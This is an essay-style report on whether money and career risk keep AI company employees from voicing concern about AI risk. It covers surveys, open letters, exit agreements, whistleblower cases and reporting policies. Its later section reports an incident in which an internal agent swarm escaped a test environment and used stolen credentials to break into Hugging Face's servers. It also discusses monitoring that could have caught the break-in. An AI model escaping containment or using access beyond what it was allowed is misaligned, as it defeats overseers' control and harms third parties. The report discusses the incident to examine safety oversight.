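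This is consistent with disagreement on the merits, but it does not rule out motivated reasoning, which can most easily affect forecasts that nobody can yet check. Koçak and colleagues made no claim about why the speakers argued as they did, and noted that the arguments people state may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what American adults expect from AI with what Anthropic's staff, who have very large stakes in it, expect. According to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations. By 2030, 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level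 discovery. Over half of staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers.

These expectations remove one common reason for dismissing AI risk. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. People at Anthropic who expect AI to match a Nobel laureate within four years are unlikely to agree, though they could still think it will be easy to control.

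The staff's answers also implied faster economic growth. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median result for American growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public, according to the Korean summary. If staff do look forward to such a boom, they have a stronger motive to ignore bad news under Bénabou's model. But they did not seem to hold the convenient belief that AI will soon do most people's work without putting many of them out of a job. Staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link about as strong among staff as among the public.

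This is modest evidence against the financial argument. Job losses are a much more familiar harm than human extinction, and Anthropic's leaders have talked about them openly, so employees who expect job losses are agreeing with them. Anthropic ran the survey itself, and about a quarter of its staff took part. Staff may also overestimate how fast AI will progress, because they profit from fast progress or because people who expect it are more eager to join.

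### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing this research. Fortune (2026) described these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

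The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety.

The signatures of Anthropic's founders, each with billions of dollars at stake, are strong evidence against the crudest version of the financial argument. If a big enough stake made it impossible to acknowledge that AI might escape human control, these people should have been the last to sign. (They may have had other motives for warning about AI, which a later section considers.)

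An ordinary employee's signature is harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape its wording. An OpenAI engineer who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with management, which takes much less courage than contradicting it. Some people may have signed partly because their bosses had.

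Signing did not commit anyone to much either. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the drafting for asking only for preparations and not spelling out the full scale of the danger, which let people with quite different views sign. Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or machines replacing humanity. The request also left the companies free to carry on as before, and any eventual slowdown would apply to their rivals too, so an employee who cared mainly about the share price could have signed without much discomfort.

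Some people added comments, and a user of the code-sharing site GitHub copied all 70 public ones, along with the launch-day list, in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of the comments did more than repeat company policy. One Google employee worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. An OpenAI employee who works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, was "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Another OpenAI employee thought the world might urgently need an indefinite ban on AI development.

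Other signatories sounded much calmer, so the number of signatures does not measure how worried each person was. An Anthropic engineer did not think the current pace of progress was dangerous yet. A senior researcher at Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis. A roboticist at OpenAI insisted that America should keep its lead.

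New evidence may have persuaded some of the signatories. Shortly before the letter appeared, the public learned that an internal OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One OpenAI signatory said recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had thought. People who disagree on the merits would be expected to change their minds when they see new evidence, although the event may also have made it more respectable to voice concern.

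### How many signed

The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated the share of each company's employees who signed on the first day. Mowshowitz quotes his figures, which appear below beside shares calculated from other headcounts. The other headcount for Anthropic, 5,300, comes from Fore's report on the company's listing. The rest come from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), which put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000 and that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000.

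| Company | Signatures | LinkedIn headcount | Share | Share with the other headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 3.5% or more |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 0.1% |

Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's website for each company's name. This method can count people twice, since some entries read "Google DeepMind, Google" and some comments also mention a company, but the error is probably small. The copy on GitHub, made the same day, lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

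The headcounts are a bigger problem, because they depend on LinkedIn profiles. Some former employees never update theirs, and some current employees don't have one. For Google, Trask's figure of about 10,000 seems to cover mainly its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, but the signatories also include people from Google's cloud business and other parts of the company. Dividing by everyone at Alphabet makes the share look tiny, but most of those people don't work on AI models and may never have heard of the letter.

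None of the headcounts separates researchers from recruiters, lawyers and sales staff. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had focused on prominent people, and that far more than 4% of the most prominent had signed. If so, the share among senior researchers could be several times the company average.

Even accurate signing rates would not show how many employees are worried, because some worried employees might not have signed. They might distrust the government, dislike petitions or have been on holiday. If only worried people signed, and one in three of them did, OpenAI's 3.3% would mean that about 10% of its staff were worried. If only one in ten did, the share would be 33%. The signing rate is compatible with the guess by Leo Gao, who signed, that few of his colleagues take extinction seriously, but also with many more of them being worried.

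The differences in signing rates between companies don't fit the financial argument. Anthropic's employees had some of the largest stakes in AI, yet they were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. Google's employees, whose shares also depend on its advertising business, seem to have been the least likely to sign. If a larger stake in AI kept people from admitting concern, we would expect roughly the reverse. But Anthropic attracts people who are already worried, and its chief executive signed, so the comparison doesn't show what the same people would have done with fewer shares.

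OpenAI's endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier" may have led considerably more of its employees to sign. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed another letter, which supported Anthropic's limits on military uses of AI and pressed their own employers to adopt similar ones. Signing that letter was closer to dissent. When Axios counted, it had just over 160 signatures from Google and just over 40 from OpenAI. On its first day, "Pacing the Frontier" drew about eight times as many signatures from OpenAI but only slightly more from Google. This is only weak evidence that the endorsement mattered, because the letters were about different subjects and the February one was still collecting names when Axios counted.

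The July letter is strong evidence against the claim that people with a lot of money in AI cannot admit to serious danger, because hundreds of them would hardly have signed if that were true. It provides almost no evidence about whether money makes the typical employee somewhat less worried, since a petition that two employers had endorsed could easily have attracted 4% of staff either way.

Of the 1,134 signatories on the launch-day list, 267, or nearly a quarter, were anonymous. They included many people at Anthropic, whose chief executive's name was near the top of the page. Those employees can hardly have feared that he would object to the letter. They may have been worried about colleagues, future employers or strangers on the internet, or they may have preferred to keep their opinions out of search results.

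## What speaking up can cost an employee

Some employees who worry about AI sign letters anonymously, as many did with "Pacing the Frontier", and others tell only their friends. They are less like Upton Sinclair's man, whose salary depends on his not understanding something, than like C. E. M. Joad's parson, who may see the force of an argument but will not admit it.

An employee who speaks up could lose their job and any equity that has not vested. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, though the two sides dispute why. Few companies train the largest models, and their managers tend to know each other, so a bad reference from one can hurt someone's chances at the others. An engineer on a work visa who loses their job may have only weeks to find another employer or leave the country. Friends at work may take criticism of the company personally, especially if they own shares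 in it. A safety researcher who leaves also loses access to unreleased models, and so may have to give up the work that seemed most useful.

Some of these costs don't require a dismissal. A manager can leave a critic off the next interesting project and never say why.

Software engineers elsewhere describe similar pressures. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21, across five continents. Personal insecurity and company incentives limited what these engineers could do about their concerns, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them. The sample cannot show how common these obstacles are, but a 2024 survey of 421 developers, described by IT Brew (2026), gives some idea. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most said they would turn a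 blind eye if work put them in a compromising position.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI put unusual pressure on departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her reports. The promise lasted for life, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. Some people had only seven days to sign, and anyone who refused risked losing vested shares.

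OpenAI's terms for departing employees surprised even people who knew the industry. In a discussion that the user simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, one commenter explained that people who quit normally lose only their unvested shares, and that companies usually offer a little extra severance pay for a signature. The commenter later added a correction, calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

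Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on forecasting AI progress. He came to believe that advanced AI had a 70% chance of destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. According to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted, he told Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". He said Altman claimed to agree but nothing much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers.

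He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, and TIME put it at roughly $2 million. On LessWrong he said it was about 85% of his family's wealth, so by his own valuation, refusing to sign would have left the family with around $300,000. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, but he didn't yet know what he would say and wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it.

The biographical article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* says he confirmed that May that he had kept the shares. He did not give up $2 million in the end, but his decision is still good evidence that a very large stake does not silence everyone, because he expected to lose the money when he made it. Although he refused to sign, the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined still limited what he could say.

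OpenAI changed its policy within days of Piper's first report. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also promised to drop the clause from its exit papers and to release people who had already agreed to it, unless OpenAI had promised not to criticise them in return. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

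Altman said that he had not known about the equity provision and should have. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounts that documents leaked to Vox showed he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. He may have signed them without reading them closely, so this does not settle what he knew. In a 2025 court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying directly to employees about the provision.

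According to Quartz, OpenAI told CNBC that it had never taken vested equity away, even from people who did not sign. But the threat could still pressure employees to sign, because someone with a week to decide and most of the family's savings at stake could not have known that the company would never carry it out.

The secrecy also made it hard to interpret the silence of former employees, who would be expected to disclose any worries that fear had kept them from raising while employed. Former OpenAI employees who said nothing before May 2024 may have had no worries, or they may have signed an agreement they could not mention. One LessWrong commenter thought that people with such secret agreements should not hold positions where others might take their silence about a company as a good sign. Signing could therefore damage a person's career too, at least among people who care about AI safety.

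### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 after four months. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

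Anthropic employees' shares begin to vest after six months, and Coxon left after four, so he received none. He said in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, so in principle he could profit from damaging Anthropic, but he warned that the whole industry, including OpenAI, might kill everyone, which makes that motive less plausible.

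Coxon lost his Anthropic shares because he quit, and would have lost them even if he had said nothing. Waiting until November would have saved only the first instalment, an eighth of the total if the shares vested evenly over four years. Kokotajlo's shares, by contrast, had already vested, but OpenAI's papers made keeping them conditional on giving up his freedom to criticise the company. Coxon's resignation shows how strongly he felt, but it is not evidence that Anthropic punishes people for speaking up.

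Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing on. Outsiders cannot check his judgment of where the race was heading the way they could check a report of a forged safety test. His judgment is more credible because he gave up money to express it, but he could be sincere and still be wrong.

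### Evidence from accounting fraud

Accounting fraud can be studied in larger samples. A company that exaggerates its profits can push up its share price, which makes its employees' stock options more valuable. An employee with options who exposes the fraud would therefore reduce their own wealth. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tested whether options keep employees quiet, using 663 companies that had faced shareholder lawsuits.

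While they were misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. Among the misreporting companies, the average was 2.44% where no employee blew the whistle and 1.37% where one did. Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by granting options, which give employees a reason to stay silent.

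In a published reply, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and wanted further research to rule out other explanations. One possibility is that a fast-growing company might hand out many options because it is short of cash, and exaggerate its profits because investors expect so much of it. Its employees might also be too enthusiastic to suspect anything. Options would then be correlated with silence even if nobody had knowingly kept a secret. The study measured whether people spoke, so it can't distinguish employees who hid the truth from employees who never saw it.

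In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Among whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their duties change significantly.

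That percentage comes from very few people. Dyck and colleagues studied 27 cases of employee whistleblowing in detail and gave two figures for the share of whistleblowers who hid their identities, 45% and 37%. The lower figure fits their other numbers, because it means that 10 people stayed anonymous and 17 did not, and 14 out of 17 is 82%.

Many of the 17 whistleblowers also had to change industry, and often moved to another town to escape harassment. James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, would "never get a job in Corporate America again", according to his lawyer. Several said they would not blow the whistle a second time. Dyck and colleagues point out that people who expected the worst treatment probably never came forward, so these cases may understate the consequences of speaking up. Five of the 17 sued for wrongful dismissal, but it is unclear whether they were fired for speaking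 up or spoke up in revenge for being fired.

Money can also encourage people to speak up. Under an American law against defrauding the government, whistleblowers can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, and three people in the sample collected $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are more often available, but only 14% in other industries. Legal protection from retaliation, which Congress strengthened in 2002, had no detectable effect. The fraud law offers no reward for reporting a lawful but risky decision to launch an AI model, because there is no stolen money to recover.

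Exposing a fraud also hurts colleagues who own shares. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the news of a fraud. Suppose an employee has an option to buy shares at $50 when they trade at $60. A 20% fall takes the price to $48, and the option goes from being worth $10 per share to nothing if used that day. Anthropic's employees are less exposed because their average exercise price is $2.91. A 20% fall from the offer price of $83 would reduce the value of their options by about 21%.

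Warnings about AI risk may not move a company's share price. Two months after Coxon's posts, Anthropic sold its shares above the planned range. The price might have been higher without him, but there was no collapse for his former colleagues to resent. Investors react to fraud because they learn something the company had hidden, but they already knew that Anthropic's leaders think AI could cause a catastrophe. The experience of fraud whistleblowers is therefore probably a better guide for an employee who reveals a faked safety test than for one who publicly says the company is moving too fast.

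### One engineer's calculation

Suppose an engineer called Leila has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks that her company should delay its next model. That is not an extravagant sum for the industry. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Particle News, which summarised a Wall Street Journal analysis. Leila guesses that if she criticises the launch publicly, she has a 20% chance of dismissal and one chance in 1,000 of changing the decision. Her expected loss is:

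0.20 × $2,000,000 = $400,000

If a new employer would replace half of the shares she lost, the figure falls to $200,000.

To see what she gains, suppose, as in the earlier calculation about comfortable beliefs, that a delay would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point and that she values her own life at $10 million. Her personal benefit from speaking is:

$10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = $100

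A selfish engineer would keep quiet even if she fully understood the danger. But if eight billion people are at risk, speaking up saves 80,000 lives on average, at an expected cost to her of $5 per life. Even if she has overestimated the benefit a hundredfold, the cost is only $500 per life.

Leila may care about strangers and still hesitate. If she speaks up, the company launches the model anyway in 999 cases out of 1,000, and in about 200 of those she also loses her shares. She may doubt her own numbers too, since nobody can measure a one-point change in the chance of extinction. Deciding that the danger is small would spare her the dilemma, and this is one way the financial risk of speaking up could eventually change what she believes.

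She also has an ongoing reason to wait. If a quarter of her shares vest each year, waiting a year cuts her expected loss from $400,000 to $300,000, but the company will have launched the model by then. If the company also gives her new shares every year, the amount at stake may never fall.

Other people could reduce the cost. simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work repay some of what Kokotajlo stood to lose, partly to encourage others to speak up. If funders covered half of Leila's loss, her expected cost would also halve. Another commenter thought it might be better to pay for a legal challenge to OpenAI's terms, because winning would help every former employee. Someone else asked whether Kokotajlo might have done more good by signing, keeping the money and giving it away. That depends largely on whether he would have had anything important to say.

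### Signing together

Signing a joint letter is less risky than speaking up alone, because a company can fire one critic much more easily than a hundred. A hundred signatures are also harder to ignore. The chances in this table are again invented, and each signer has $2 million at stake.

| People who sign | Chance that each is dismissed | Expected cost to each | Chance of changing the decision | Group's cost per percentage point |
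|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $400,000 | 0.1% | $4 million |
| 10 | 10% | $200,000 | 0.5% | $4 million |
| 100 | 1% | $20,000 | 5% | $400,000 |

With these numbers, ten people achieve no more for their risk than Leila does alone, while a hundred achieve ten times as much. Reaching a hundred is difficult because the first few to sign take most of the risk if nobody follows. Organisers can deal with this by collecting names in confidence and publishing them only once there are enough, but they still have to persuade people who would be happy to let their colleagues sign instead.

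In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, a group including nine of its current and former employees signed an open letter. They asked AI companies to stop using such agreements, let employees raise safety concerns anonymously and support "a culture of open criticism". Five former employees gave their names, but several current ones signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo told the New York Times. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

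Former employees cannot be fired, which makes it easier for them to act together. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Markov, submitted a joint filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. But former employees cannot threaten to stop work, and their knowledge of the company gradually goes out of date.

When employees leave one at a time, the next letter also becomes harder to organise. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that, by August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left over several months. He described people giving up individually, with no coordinated protest. If they had all made demands together before leaving, OpenAI would have faced losing nearly half the group at once. Widder and colleagues similarly concluded that engineers need the collective power to resolve ethical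 problems as well as help in recognising them.

### Misjudging what colleagues think

Employees can also stay quiet because they wrongly believe that nobody agrees with them. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person takes the others' silence as a sign that they are not worried, and gives them the same impression by staying quiet too.

Silence at a meeting is only weak evidence that colleagues are not worried about AI risk. Suppose Leila has nine colleagues and thinks it equally likely that six of them are worried or that only one is. Each worried colleague has a 10% chance of mentioning it at a given meeting. If six are worried, the chance that nobody mentions it is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If one is worried, it is 90%. After one quiet meeting, she should still think there is a 37% chance that six are worried, down from 50%. More quiet meetings would lower that figure further, but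 by less than if each meeting were independent, because a colleague who is afraid to speak at one meeting is probably still afraid at the next.

One outspoken person can lead several others to speak up. On a team with five worried people, the first might speak whatever the others do, the second only if one other person has, the third only if two have, and so on. All five end up speaking. If the first person resigns before speaking, the other four remain worried, but none of them says anything.

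Coxon's account suggests that something like this may happen at AI companies. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Junior staff who only read the interviews would underestimate how worried their seniors are. After his post, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that one of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that "Jacob is correct here".

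The episode may not show much about whether employees misjudge their colleagues' views, though. Anthropic's chief executive had already publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, so Hubinger's opinion was hardly forbidden. And if Leo Gao is right that most of his colleagues at OpenAI do not take extinction seriously, a worried employee there who feels alone has judged the others correctly.

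No one seems to have measured this at an AI company, but an anonymous survey could easily do so. It could ask employees how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they expect their colleagues' average answer to be. If the guesses were much lower than the true average, publishing the results inside the company might be enough to get people talking. At a company known for its concern about AI risk, the guesses might instead be too high, and sceptics could be the ones keeping quiet as a result.

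### Leaving with good prospects

Skilled AI staff risk much less than most people when they quarrel with an employer. In an article for Stack Overflow, Widder (2022) urged software engineers with unresolved ethical concerns to leave, because they were in such demand that they would face at most a short gap in employment or a small pay cut. This is broadly consistent with the later finding that engineers often lack power, since they could easily find another job but the project that troubled them would continue without them.

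Competition for AI researchers has since reduced one financial cost of changing jobs. In December 2025, OpenAI ended the six-month wait before new employees' shares began to vest (Fortune, 2025). Someone who resigned from OpenAI after four months, as Coxon did from Anthropic, might now leave with some shares.

Investors are interested in former employees. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher whose new company was one day old and had no name. It was already attracting heavy interest. He was trying not to think about his vested OpenAI shares, which he could not yet sell. People like him can find new work quickly and still have a lot of money tied up in their former employer.

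Open critics have done well too. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. About a million people visited the website of its scenario *AI 2027* in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. He probably reached far more people than he could have by staying at OpenAI. Markov was working at Anthropic when he made his declaration against Altman. Leila's calculation overestimates the expected loss for people like these because it leaves out the new job and the larger audience.

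But these are the departures that journalists noticed. Someone who spoke up, lost a visa and went home to a worse job is unlikely to get the same attention, so the successful cases make the average outcome look better than it is. Critics of a single company can also look for work at its rivals. Markov, for example, moved to Anthropic. Coxon criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same post, which leaves fewer potential employers for a researcher who wants to keep working on the most capable models.

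## How AI companies have handled disagreement about risk

Employees who worry about a new model usually tell somebody at work first, rather than resigning or calling a journalist. What happens next depends on who has to respond. The table shows how a concern moves outwards from the employee's own team.

| Where the employee takes it | Who decides | What the employee may hear back | How the concern can get lost |
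|---|---|---|---|
| A manager or executive | The people responsible for the launch | A quick answer, perhaps about the schedule | The deadline wins |
| An internal forum or a research paper | Nobody in particular, or whoever approves publication | Counter-arguments, or requests for changes | No one has to act on it |
| A formal reporting channel | Human resources or lawyers | An acknowledgement, perhaps an outcome | Investigators look for a broken rule and find none |
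| The board | Directors | Often nothing | Directors depend on executives for information |
| An outside evaluator | The evaluator, within limits the company sets | A published report | The company restricts time, records or publication |

### A warning by email

A swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, was behind the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. The Associated Press reports that the agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the servers, looking for information they needed for a task.

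Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report on two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives months before the incident. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees told the Times that the company added no new security measures.

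According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, staff also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily decisions about security. They said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, is not closely involved. A president presumably cares about launch dates too, so an objection to the schedule may go to someone who wants to keep to it.

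The evidence here is better than in most such stories because reporters saw the emails and later findings support the two employees. Sabin (2026), covering the company's own technical report in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, found that weeks before the break-in OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that in October the company ran its new monitors on the old records, and they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This test probably overstates how well the monitors work, because engineers who build a monitor after a break-in know what it should catch. Still, better monitoring of the kind the employees wanted might have given OpenAI a day's notice.

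Outsiders don't know how many other warnings the same executives received. If they got fifty a month and most came to nothing, dismissing one was less careless than it looks now.

Their reply also doesn't show that they disbelieved the warning. They may have accepted it but thought the launch date mattered more. Money could explain that choice even if it didn't change anyone's beliefs, which is a different failing from the one Upton Sinclair described.

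### What the reporting policies cover

Employees who fail to persuade executives can file a formal report. The policy that OpenAI (2024) published in October allowed staff to report to their manager, human resources, the legal team or an "Integrity Line", which the company had opened in April and which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI says it forbids retaliation against people who use these channels, and that employees may also report to government agencies.

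The current version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) dates from January and has a separate heading for AI safety concerns. Under the policy, employees who are unsure whether something counts as misconduct should report it anyway. Contractors must go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's staff. A contractor who notices something odd in a model therefore depends on their employer to report it to OpenAI.

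Formal channels work best for misconduct, such as forging a test result, because an investigator can find out what happened. An employee who thinks the whole company is moving too fast is making a forecast, not alleging misconduct, and a human resources officer has no obvious way to judge whether the forecast is right.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public set of safety commitments, had a similar gap. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it, and Anthropic promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer. But someone who thought the policy itself was too weak had no breach to report. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind's parent company has a general code of conduct that forbids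 retaliation and ends by asking employees to speak up if they see something they think isn't right. That request covers almost any concern, but the code doesn't specify who would settle a disagreement about how dangerous a model is.

In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) called OpenAI's January 2026 revision the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leaders detailed criticism of the old policy, so it was partly judging how well they had taken its advice. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that Anthropic had taken similar steps first.

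Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's summer index, and Anthropic did best, leading in five of the six areas, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The areas were broad and included transparency, safety frameworks and governance, so a company could score well on all of them and still treat a dissenting employee badly.

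Ratings of a written policy also can't show whether employees trust it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy. One difficulty is anonymity. Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* recounts that the open letter of June 2024 asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach boards and regulators. OpenAI pointed to its hotline, its leaders' office hours and question sessions with the board. But employees can't attend office hours anonymously, and anyone who calls a company's hotline has to trust the company not to identify them.

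### Research that an employer has to approve

Researchers can also raise concerns about risk in a paper, if their employer lets them publish it. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics at Google, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, said the paper ignored too much relevant work.

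Gebru set conditions for staying at Google and, in a message to colleagues, criticised how the company treated women and minorities. Google answered that it was accepting her resignation immediately. She says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

The harms in Gebru's paper were all far less severe than human extinction, and she has since criticised the attention that extinction gets. Her case suggests that a company can react badly to unwelcome research on any sort of harm. If so, some resistance to discussing AI risk may have little to do with whether catastrophe sounds far-fetched.

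Researchers at OpenAI have complained about limits on what they could publish. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on preparing for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that he objected to increasingly tight restrictions on what he could say in published research. He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he left, because they often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. He seems to have left on good terms, since Altman had commented on drafts of his farewell post. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what the company published, and that this discouraged people from writing about the risks.

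Companies have legitimate reasons to review papers before publication, since a paper can reveal trade secrets or show people how to misuse a model. But outsiders see only the papers that are published. Someone who judged OpenAI's researchers by their publications could conclude that they had few worries, when the worried ones could not get approval to publish.

### Going to the board

A board has the formal power to overrule executives. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of the staff then threatened to leave, and he returned within days. According to Fortune, the board lost three members focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

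OpenAI's employees had a financial stake in the outcome. The company had been arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's firing put the sale in doubt. But the directors had barely explained their decision, and many employees liked Altman, so the staff might have revolted even without the shares. The directors also had not said that safety was their reason. Still, anyone at OpenAI who thought of taking a concern to the board had seen how quickly the company could replace its directors.

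In May 2024, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise on its most important safety decisions. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman, the chief executive, would lead it. An employee appealing against Altman could hardly expect a fair hearing from a committee he led. Altman left the committee that September.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control future AI systems more capable than people, and he thought the company was protecting its models and methods poorly against foreign spies. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) relays Aschenbrenner's account that he shared a memo about this with the board after a serious security incident, and that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so.

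OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shown a harmless brainstorming document to three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than just warning him, because of the memo to the board. If someone else confirmed this, it would reflect very badly on OpenAI.

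Office politics could also have played a part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined the attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time.

### Letting outsiders look

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that a company allows to test its models or inspect its safety practices. Evaluators can help an employee who has lost an internal argument, because they may reach the same conclusion and their jobs do not depend on the company.

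After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two organisations examine its internal records: METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which does research on AI safety. Their report, published in late August, gave outsiders a clearer picture of how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI would probably not have given them this access if it had wanted only to deny the danger.

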